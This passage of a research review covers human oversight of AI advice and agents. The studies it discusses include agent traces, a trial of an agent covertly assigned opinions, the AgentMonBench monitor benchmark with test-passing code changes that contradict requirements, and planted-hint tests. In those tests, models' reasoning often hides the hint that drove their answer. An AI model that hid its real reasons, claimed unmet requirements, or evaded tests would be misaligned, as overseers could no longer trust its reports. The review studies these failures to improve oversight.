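Forcing also has a drawback when the AI is right. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they arrived before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. A pharmacist who has already entered "halve" is better protected against a wrong recommendation to stop metformin, but she may also be harder to convince when stopping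 is right. If the agent is usually more accurate than she is, routine forcing could make the pair's decisions worse. Forcing makes more sense for types of cases where the agent is known to be weak.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

The best evidence that written reasons can help professionals comes from Spitzer and colleagues' own experiment. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and asked for a diagnosis in the radiologist's own words. One group worked without AI. The other three saw the output of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, in one of three formats:

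- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, in about 63 words;
- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, in about 209 words;
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, in about 189 words.

Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy over having no AI. The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so their ratings did not reflect the difference in accuracy.

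However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. One extra right answer that nine in ten radiologists accepted could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step format still did better. When they compared only cases where all formats were equally right or wrong, they found no significant benefit from the step-by-step format, but this also excluded some of the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

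Step-by-step reasoning seems to have made radiologists more willing to accept GPT-4's diagnoses when they were right. They accepted right diagnoses 91% to 94% of the time with the reasoning, compared with 81% to 90% with the short answer. This is an improvement, since their acceptance of wrong diagnoses didn't rise with it. They adopted those about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list.

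But it is unclear how closely the radiologists checked the reasoning, because they accepted correct diagnoses just as readily when the explanation contained errors as when it did not. They may have judged the diagnosis against the images and used the explanation as a guide to what to look for, which would fit Fok and Weld's argument about verification.

The ranked list did worst. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted that diagnosis between 63% and 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that naming five options makes the list seem complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. The list also had less room to give reasons for each option. This result counts against ranked lists, but not necessarily against Miller's evaluative AI, which would not rank the options.

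GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. The best explanation in the experiment therefore still didn't produce complementary performance.

### Smaller gains and different formats

Two experiments with pictures and highlighted regions found smaller effects. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that the accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with plain AI support and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. The gain was statistically significant, but only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 did not change. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when the AI also marked the parts of the image that influenced it, though the last gain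 was not statistically significant. In both experiments, most of the AI's benefit could have come from its predictions rather than its explanations.

Reviews of the field give different impressions depending on what they count. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, examined 140 studies, of which 53 dealt with explanations or ways of showing uncertainty. Of these, 38 found benefits, a much higher proportion than the 5 out of 13 in the review by Jackson and colleagues. But the 38 include studies in which confidence scores helped, or in which clinicians found the AI easier to interpret, whereas Jackson and colleagues counted tests of whether explanations changed performance. Strong and colleagues also note 22 studies in which the format mattered, and some formats increased mental effort or over-reliance.

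An explanation's format can affect how long a decision takes even if it doesn't affect the decision. In Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 general practitioners used a conversational AI to distinguish between lung diseases such as early cancer and tuberculosis. The AI explained its diagnoses with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or text with the important phrases highlighted, and each doctor used all four formats.

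| Format | Accuracy | Average time | Trust (out of 5) | Doctors who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 seconds | 4.05 | 5 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 seconds | 3.53 | 2 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 seconds | 3.02 | 3 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 seconds | 4.17 | 8 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but the doctors chose from only three answers and were nearly always right, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference. It also had no group without an explanation. The results for time are more informative. The flowchart was slowest with both the more reliable AI and the less reliable one. The decision tree took 79 seconds with the more reliable AI and 107 with the less reliable one, while the table took 85 and 91. A format that helps doctors accept a recommendation quickly may therefore slow them down when they need to check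 one. The table was the fastest on average but the least trusted, so a hospital that chose a format by trust ratings would not choose it.

Other experiments test an AI's recommendations and reasons together. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. In about half of them, an AI assistant listened in and displayed possible diagnoses with brief rationales, as well as questions to ask. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately hard, the doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, and one author works for the company that makes the assistant. The experiment also did not test the assistant without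 rationales, so their contribution to the result is unknown.

The study's method of measuring over-reliance is worth copying. Even in the consultations without AI, the assistant produced suggestions, but the software hid them from the doctor. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of cases if the suggestion was visible and in 38.8% if it was hidden. Without the hidden suggestions, all of the 55.8% would have looked like over-reliance, although doctors often made the same mistakes unaided. The 17-point difference could be due to the AI's influence, but it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09).

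### Reviewing an agent's consultation

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google and Harvard tested how well doctors review a whole consultation that a diagnostic agent submits for approval (*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, 2025). Google's agent, g-AMIE, interviews a patient by text but must not give individual medical advice. It then writes a note in four parts: what the patient reported, any measurements, an assessment with possible diagnoses and their justification, and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.

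The supervising doctor sees all of this on a screen that Google designed with the help of 10 physicians. The transcript of the interview is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can edit the note and the message, and then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Because the transcript is next to the note, the doctor can check the agent's summary without searching for the source.

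Actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios. Each scenario went to the agent, to one of 20 early-career doctors, and to one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. All of them had to follow the same rule against giving advice. Another 20 doctors, typically with 12 years' experience, reviewed the resulting notes without knowing whether a person or the agent had written them. Independent doctors then rated the work.

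| | Agent | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Raters approved of the overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The agent's consultations led to the best results after review, but the reviewers added little to its diagnoses. Their edits improved diagnostic quality in 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Raters also considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of the agent's cases. In the other half, the usual problem was that the reviewer had not made edits the raters thought necessary. Some of this may be disagreement about what the notes were for, since different reviewers had the patient, the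 next doctor or the billing department in mind. But the pattern is what one would expect when the reviewer is less accurate than the agent.

Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing an agent's case than they would on a full text consultation, though the consultation times came from an earlier study rather than a control group. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the agent's notes than on notes written by people, probably because the agent wrote more. In interviews, they described reading and editing the notes as hard work.

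The reviewers often shortened the agent's notes, for example by deleting the justification for its list of diagnoses. They may have found the justification useless, or they may have found it helpful while deciding but not wanted it in the patient's record. The study doesn't show which, because every reviewer had the justification.

One justification contained a serious error. The agent missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore argued that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A doctor who reads the justification can check the transcript for the symptom, but one who reads only the conclusion has no reason to suspect the mistake. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected invented or misremembered facts of this kind, which is encouraging for explanations that cite checkable facts. The reviewers were less successful at improving the medical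 judgement.

The reviewers didn't know which notes came from the agent, so the experiment can't show how they would have treated notes they knew came from an AI. They might have been more suspicious or more deferential.

### Screening innovations

The clearest comparison of bare recommendations with written reasons comes from outside medicine. MIT Solve, a platform that funds projects with a social purpose, receives far more applications than it can examine in depth. In a field experiment, Jacqueline Lane, Léonard Boussioux, Charles Ayoubi and colleagues had 72 experts affiliated with the platform and 156 members of its wider community screen 48 real entries to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions about whether an entry was good enough to go on to the next stage.

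The experiment had three conditions: screeners worked alone, with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of these conditions.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations than those without it, especially when rejecting entries. Screeners with AI made better decisions than people alone, whether they saw only the recommendation or also written reasons for it. The written reasons increased agreement further but did not improve decisions.

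Agreeing with the AI more often had improved quality up to that point, but an invented example shows how further agreement can fail to help. Suppose that screeners who see bare recommendations still disagree with the AI about 20 entries in 100, and that written reasons persuade them to accept its recommendation on 10 of these. If the AI is right about five of the 10 and wrong about the other five, the screeners correct five mistakes and make five new ones, so agreement rises by 10 points and quality stays the same.

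GPT-4 may well have been right less often in these disputes than overall. A bare recommendation to fail an entry already prompts the screener to look for an obvious defect, and most of the easy corrections happen then. The remaining disputes will tend to concern taste and judgement, where GPT-4 has no special advantage but can still write a confident paragraph.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, supports this account. It divides the criteria into objective ones, which concern measurable facts, and subjective ones, which depend on opinion. Written reasons made no significant difference when the AI failed an entry on objective criteria. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. Experts were as susceptible as everyone else. Their knowledge of the field may have helped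 little because there are no facts to check the AI against on subjective criteria.

The later paper found that screeners agreed more when the text was persuasive and its judgements on different criteria were consistent. Neither quality shows that a recommendation is right. A language model can easily write a consistent account of a weak argument, and in this experiment the same process generated both the recommendations and the reasons, so the reasons were not a separate check.

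Screeners with AI were also 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry, according to the earlier version. Failing more entries saves work at an early stage, but wrongful rejections are hard to discover because a rejected project may never be carried out. Lane and colleagues report what they call suggestive evidence that written reasons led screeners to reject promising but unconventional entries more often. Quality is also harder to measure here than in medicine, because early-stage innovations have no equivalent of a correct diagnosis.

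The choice between stopping metformin and halving it is more like a subjective criterion than an objective one. If the result carries over, a pharmacist would be most open to persuasion about this choice, where the agent's argument is hardest to check.

The data on mouse activity were more encouraging. Screeners who clicked more while considering an AI recommendation to fail an entry on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, particularly when the AI gave a written reason. They may have checked the reason and found it inadequate, or they may have disagreed from the start and looked for support for their view.

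## Experiments with people reviewing an agent's work

A radiologist who doubts an AI's diagnosis can look at the scan again, but a person who doubts an agent's result first has to find out where it went wrong, and the agent may have taken dozens of steps. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of containing an error that spoils the result. If the errors are independent and the agent never corrects them, a result that took 40 steps is wrong 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%, of the time. When the result is wrong, usually only one of the 40 steps contains an error, and the reviewer has to find it.

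A supervisor has to do more than read the agent's steps. According to older automation research that Sun and colleagues draw on, she has to notice what happened, understand why it matters and anticipate what may follow. In the metformin case, the pharmacist would have to notice that the agent never opened the imaging schedule, understand that a scan could settle the decision, and anticipate that the man will miss tonight's dose unless she lifts the hold. She has to keep these facts in mind together because they depend on one another. For example, if the low eGFR was temporary, the hold is no longer justified.

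Sun and colleagues, citing Mitchell and colleagues among others, also warn that an agent's activities can become too numerous and complex for a person to follow and evaluate. A supervisor who can't follow the work can still click "approve", so her approval alone is poor evidence that she checked it.

### Errors missed in a full trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested the effect of showing supervisors everything an agent does. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays a full record of its actions. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used it to run three tasks at the same time: putting a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website, and working out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

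The person and the agent together got 1 of 9 finished attempts wrong for the pizza, 5 of 10 for the recipes and 10 of 12 for the aquarium. The most common problem at the aquarium was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which happened six times. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

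Some errors were in the trace itself. One participant read that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket contained two. Other participants had doubts but didn't pursue them. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point," and trusted the result anyway.

The tasks were low-stakes errands, and a pharmacist would presumably be more careful with a patient. But she would also have less time, and even the participants found the trace repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

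### Three ways to summarise the trace

For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand, each linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted:

- a *flowchart* of the agent's main actions in order;
- a *citation* summary, which justified the answer in a short text with clickable references;
- a *specification*, which listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick for each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

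Twelve employees, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They could also say that they had too little information, which the researchers counted as the right response for some tasks. Two of the three answers shown with each kind of summary were wrong.

| Summary | Success on wrong answers | Success on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
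| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

The specification did best but took longest. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Others were reassured because the summary showed evidence for every criterion they could think of.

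A sensible plan is weak evidence that an agent's answer is right, because agents that fail usually have one too. Suppose 20% of an agent's answers are wrong, and its plan looks sensible in 95% of the successful runs and 90% of the failed ones. Seeing a sensible plan lowers the chance of a wrong answer only from 20% to about 19%. Errors tend to occur while the agent carries out the plan. For example, "Look up ticket prices, multiply by four, compare with the annual pass" is a good plan, but it looks the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it. The flowchart made the plan most prominent, which may be why it did worst on wrong answers.

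Leaving out the process doesn't work either, because participants also caught errors by noticing a missing step, and several felt lost without the sequence of events. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary. One participant still ranked the specification first because only it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two formats conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any."

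### A better screen and more false confidence

The third study combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption showed the steps and screenshots behind it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this screen and four with the standard trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web and had about five minutes per answer.

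| | Standard trace | New screen | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all answers (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when participants missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

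The effect size is Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two means in units of standard deviation and corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new screen, instead of 35. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either screen, and that the two extra correct judgements came from no longer rejecting right answers. The new screen therefore didn't help participants catch more errors, though they caught them about 41 seconds sooner.

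The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard trace, participants were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer (3.64) than when they accepted a right one (5.05), so a hospital could have told them to ask for a second opinion whenever they felt unsure. With the new screen, they were about as confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.82) as when they accepted a right one (4.71), so their doubt was no longer a useful warning.

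Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. They had based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check whatever was easiest, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. A tick might deserve more trust if it depended on a tool's output, as in the method by Vineis and colleagues. This would be worth testing with reviewers.

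Twelve people are too few for firm conclusions. Only the last interval in the table excludes zero, and only barely, so the gain in speed could be due to chance. The share of errors missed, 11 of 24, is also very uncertain. If the judgements were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 65%, and the actual range is wider because each person judged several answers. The studies provide better evidence of how reviewers go wrong than of how often they do.

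Participants liked the list of assumptions and expected it to be more useful in their daily work than in the study, where the tasks weren't their own. Three disagreed with an assumption and would have changed it. Two, including one of those three, became suspicious when the list was short or empty because they thought it had probably left something out. Their suspicion was reasonable, because the agent's assumptions were hard to predict. For example, it consistently treated visitors to the Seattle Children's Museum as Washington residents and visitors to the Seattle Aquarium as non-residents. The aquarium's website required users to tick a box to claim residency, and the agent chose the easier option each time.

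### Plans, subproblems and plain steps

Part of a supervisor's difficulty may come from how an agent lays out its reasoning. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six formats on 50 participants recruited in university classes. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering. The researchers kept only the problems it had solved correctly in all six formats, then planted one error in some of the solutions.

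One format was a direct answer with little reasoning. Another was plain step-by-step reasoning (the model had been told to "think step by step"), and a third showed the most common result of several attempts. In the remaining, more structured formats, GPT-5 wrote a plan before carrying it out, split the problem into smaller problems, or applied a general template to the case.

| Format | Chosen as most helpful | Errors detected | False alarms | Right step identified |
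|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 96.2% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 91.7% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Several attempts | 0% | 93.5% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 95.8% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Smaller problems | 22% | 92.3% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template | 14% | 96.3% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

A false alarm is a participant's objection to a correct solution. The last column gives the share of participants who blamed the right step, out of those who blamed a particular step in a faulty solution.

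Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and smaller problems but detect and locate errors better with plain steps. Their figures support the claim about locating errors. Participants identified the right step in 21 of 22 cases with plain steps and in 12 of 21 with a plan, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But plain steps came last in detection, by a trivial margin. Their low false alarm rate is also uncertain because the counts are small, with 2 false alarms in 26 correct solutions, compared with 5 in 24 for smaller problems.

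The conflict between preference and performance is also fairly mild. Thirteen people chose the plan as the most helpful format, and 11 chose plain steps. Participants rated plain steps highest for ease of understanding and for how much they would rely on them. The clearest conflict involves the format with smaller problems. More people chose it than any other format as helping them evaluate a solution critically, but it produced the most false alarms.

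Detection rates here were above 90%, while people in the Microsoft study missed almost half of the wrong answers. The solutions here had only about four steps. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six formats, so a faulty solution would have stood out next to the correct ones, whereas a pharmacist checking an agent's work has no other versions to compare it with.

Still, locating an error matters in practice. If she knows only that something is wrong with the recommendation to stop metformin, she can reject it or start again, but she can order a repeat test if she sees that the agent treated one low reading as a lasting decline. This favors giving the reasons in a plain sequence, with each fact next to the conclusion it supports, and not putting a plan before the reasons.

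### An agent whose opinion depends on a coin flip

In all of these experiments, reviewers were looking for errors. Many of an agent's decisions, however, are judgement calls. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts still make such decisions themselves when they hand work to an agent. The company, which develops the Claude models, published the post together with a randomised trial of that assumption by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

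The trial's 50 participants practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory service that a fictional farming cooperative subsidised for its members. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of roughly 3% to 4%. Participants had to estimate the gain and recommend either extending the service to all farms or discontinuing it.

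They faced five decisions with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces from Anthropic's post:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare changes over time ("difference-in-differences") |
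| Which farms to cover | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts knew about neither the coin flip nor the instructions.

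The coin flip lets researchers measure the agent's influence when there is no right answer and so no errors to count. Suppose that, whatever the agent said, 80 of 100 analysts would compare changes over time and 20 would choose the alternative. About 50 get an agent that favours comparing changes over time, and about 40 of them agree with it. The other 50 get an agent that favours the alternative, and about 10 of them agree. In total, about 50 of the 100 agree with their agent. People who ignore the agent will therefore agree with it half the time on average, however popular either option is. Agreement above 50% shows that the agent influenced them.

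On the first four decisions, analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the other one. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of these decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice either way and agreed with the agent half the time by chance, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of the 86%.

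Having an opinion first gave analysts limited protection against being swayed by the agent. KIberblick reports that when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched in 60% of cases, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. In 77% of decisions, though, the agent expressed its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

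The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069), though a trial with only 50 analysts could easily miss an effect of this size. But much of the agent's influence may have been indirect, because even analysts who weighed the final numbers independently were relying on the earlier decisions that produced them. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences on those earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

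### What the analysts said about their choices

When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their decisions, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Nobody suspected that someone had assigned the agent its opinions. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately.

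The 15% is weaker evidence of self-deception than it may seem, because someone who has to justify a statistical method will normally discuss the method, not who suggested it. Repeating a good argument also isn't a failure of judgement, and the researchers leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. But a manager couldn't tell from the analysts' explanations how much the agent had shaped the analysis.

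Deferring in this way could do harm because the choices add up to a recommendation, and the same agent may advise thousands of people. If both options are defensible, an analyst who accepts the agent's choice has a defensible analysis and has saved some time. But without any instructions to take sides, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. Ten teams could therefore reach the same conclusion, believe they had done so independently, and mistake the model's tendencies for a consensus. In the metformin case, a pharmacist who always accepts "stop" over "halve" makes a defensible choice every time, but a whole region's patients might be taken off the drug because of a preference that no doctor ever examined.

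Some features of the trial probably increased the agent's influence. The agent was instructed to argue for one side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. The analysts knew statistics but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' professional experience in analysis. A pharmacist with firm views on metformin might be harder to persuade. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, none of research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI reliably changed how far analysts followed the agent, but a trial of 50 people can detect only large differences between such groups. The researchers also registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, which makes the registration somewhat less reassuring. The 72-point effect is too large for either the small sample or the late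 registration to explain.

### Faster and better work

The agent also seems to have been very useful. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI.

This comparison is weaker than the one between preferences because the coin flips decided only what the agent favoured. All 50 analysts in the trial had an agent, and those who worked without AI may have differed from them in skill, motivation or working conditions. The gap in quality is so large that the agent probably accounts for some of it, but the size of the gap is not a reliable measure of the agent's effect.

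If the benefit is even roughly real, telling analysts to work without agents would be a bad response. Herdagdelen and colleagues want ways to measure how much experts defer and to help them recognise when they do. They also suggest making decision points visible as the work proceeds and having analysts state their own assumptions. The agent could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before giving its own. Organisations should decide which choices need a person's independent judgement and allow time for it, because a signature is no longer evidence that the person made one.

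Turner proposes that individuals add a standing instruction to the file a coding agent reads before it starts work, which they can do immediately. The instruction would require the agent to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before signing an analysis, Turner would also want to know how the conclusions change under the alternatives.

These ideas are sensible, but the trial didn't test them. Asking for the analyst's view first is a form of cognitive forcing, which has had mixed results with doctors, and the 60% who switched sides had already formed a view. Presenting both arguments seems more promising because it gives the analyst something to compare. The pharmacist would read that stopping metformin is safer if her patient's kidneys are still getting worse, and that halving the dose keeps his blood sugar under control if his kidneys are stable.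 She would have one more sentence to read.

### Delegating more and understanding less

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes how 20 professionals divided work with an agent, thinking aloud as they went. The participants, whose expertise in data science varied, all took a test that a major American company uses to hire data scientists. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they completed less of the test.

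Expertise seems to have helped here, although it didn't reliably protect the analysts in Anthropic's trial. The two results are compatible because an expert can recognise the mistake in an invalid solution, but has no mistake to notice when the agent picks one of two acceptable methods. However, this study had 20 participants, who chose for themselves how much to delegate, so it can't show that delegation caused the invalid solutions. Weaker participants may have delegated more because they were struggling.

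An employer who counted finished tasks would see the experts' caution as poor productivity. That caution may also be unnecessary where the agent's verdicts are easy to confirm. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick people into revealing passwords or other secrets. Security analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real attacks per minute as those without it, and their accuracy improved by 77%. The agent's ordering of the queue and its explanations of its verdicts both contributed significantly to the efficiency gain.

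Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and the "up to" figure is the most favourable result. Putting likely attacks first in the queue would also raise the number found per minute, even if nobody read an explanation. But the result fits the theory of verification cost. An analyst can check a suspicious link in an email within seconds when an explanation points to it, whereas an argument for one statistical method over another takes longer to check.

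### Choices that never reach the supervisor

A supervisor can't weigh an assumption or a choice that nobody reports to her. One solution is to have a second AI, a *monitor*, read the agent's work and pick out the decisions she should see. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test how well models do this in software engineering. It has three parts:

- In *SpecGAP*, the researchers deleted conditions from a task's written requirements. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the requirements no longer mention. A missing rule about how to score unanswered questions, for instance, can reverse a ranking of AI models.
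- In *SilentSwap*, they changed what the code does without making any existing test fail. One change replaced a check for exactly matching answers with a check for similar meaning, so the resulting score meant something different.
- *FeedbackTrace* uses 100 real coding sessions, most of which contain a decision that the user later objected to. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision.

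SilentSwap is the most worrying for anyone who relies on tests, because the code passes all of them but its behaviour contradicts the requirements. A supervisor who sees that all tests passed has a true and apparently strong reason to approve it.

On FeedbackTrace, none of the eight recent models tested scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures, which cover identifying the decision and finding the evidence for it. The models usually did better when software first sorted the raw record into activities, each made up of a request, the agent's actions and its response, with links to the original text. On SilentSwap, this raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for locating the evidence from 0.46 to 0.67. The sorting follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model, so it can't add a step that the agent never took.

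The benchmark tests monitors, not the people who would read their warnings, and a monitor that flags too much would add to the supervisor's work. FeedbackTrace identifies important decisions from users' complaints, so it misses any that users didn't notice, such as an agent estimating a price or dropping incomplete records. The planted changes in the other two parts partly make up for this, since they don't depend on a user noticing anything.

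## Tests of whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A supervisor can't tell from reading a rationale whether it gives the model's real reasons, because a true account and an invented one can be identical. An engineer can learn more by changing something the model reads or writes and running it again, which doesn't require looking inside the model.

### Planting a hint

In the planted-hint test, the engineer asks a model a multiple-choice chemistry question, records the answer, then asks again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch. The engineer then checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. If the reasoning gives a chemical argument for B without mentioning the professor, it is unfaithful.

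*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the right option always came in the same position. The models then often picked that position even when it was wrong, which cut their accuracy by as much as 36%, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic planted hints for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

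*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in all. Five of the hints were pieces of text, and they moved a model to the hinted wrong answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning openly relied on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more open about relying on the hint.

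Young also scored the same cases by a second method. It accepted any reasoning that contained telltale words such as "professor" and used a vote of three other models to decide the rest.

| Planted hint | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to keywords and vote |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
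| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

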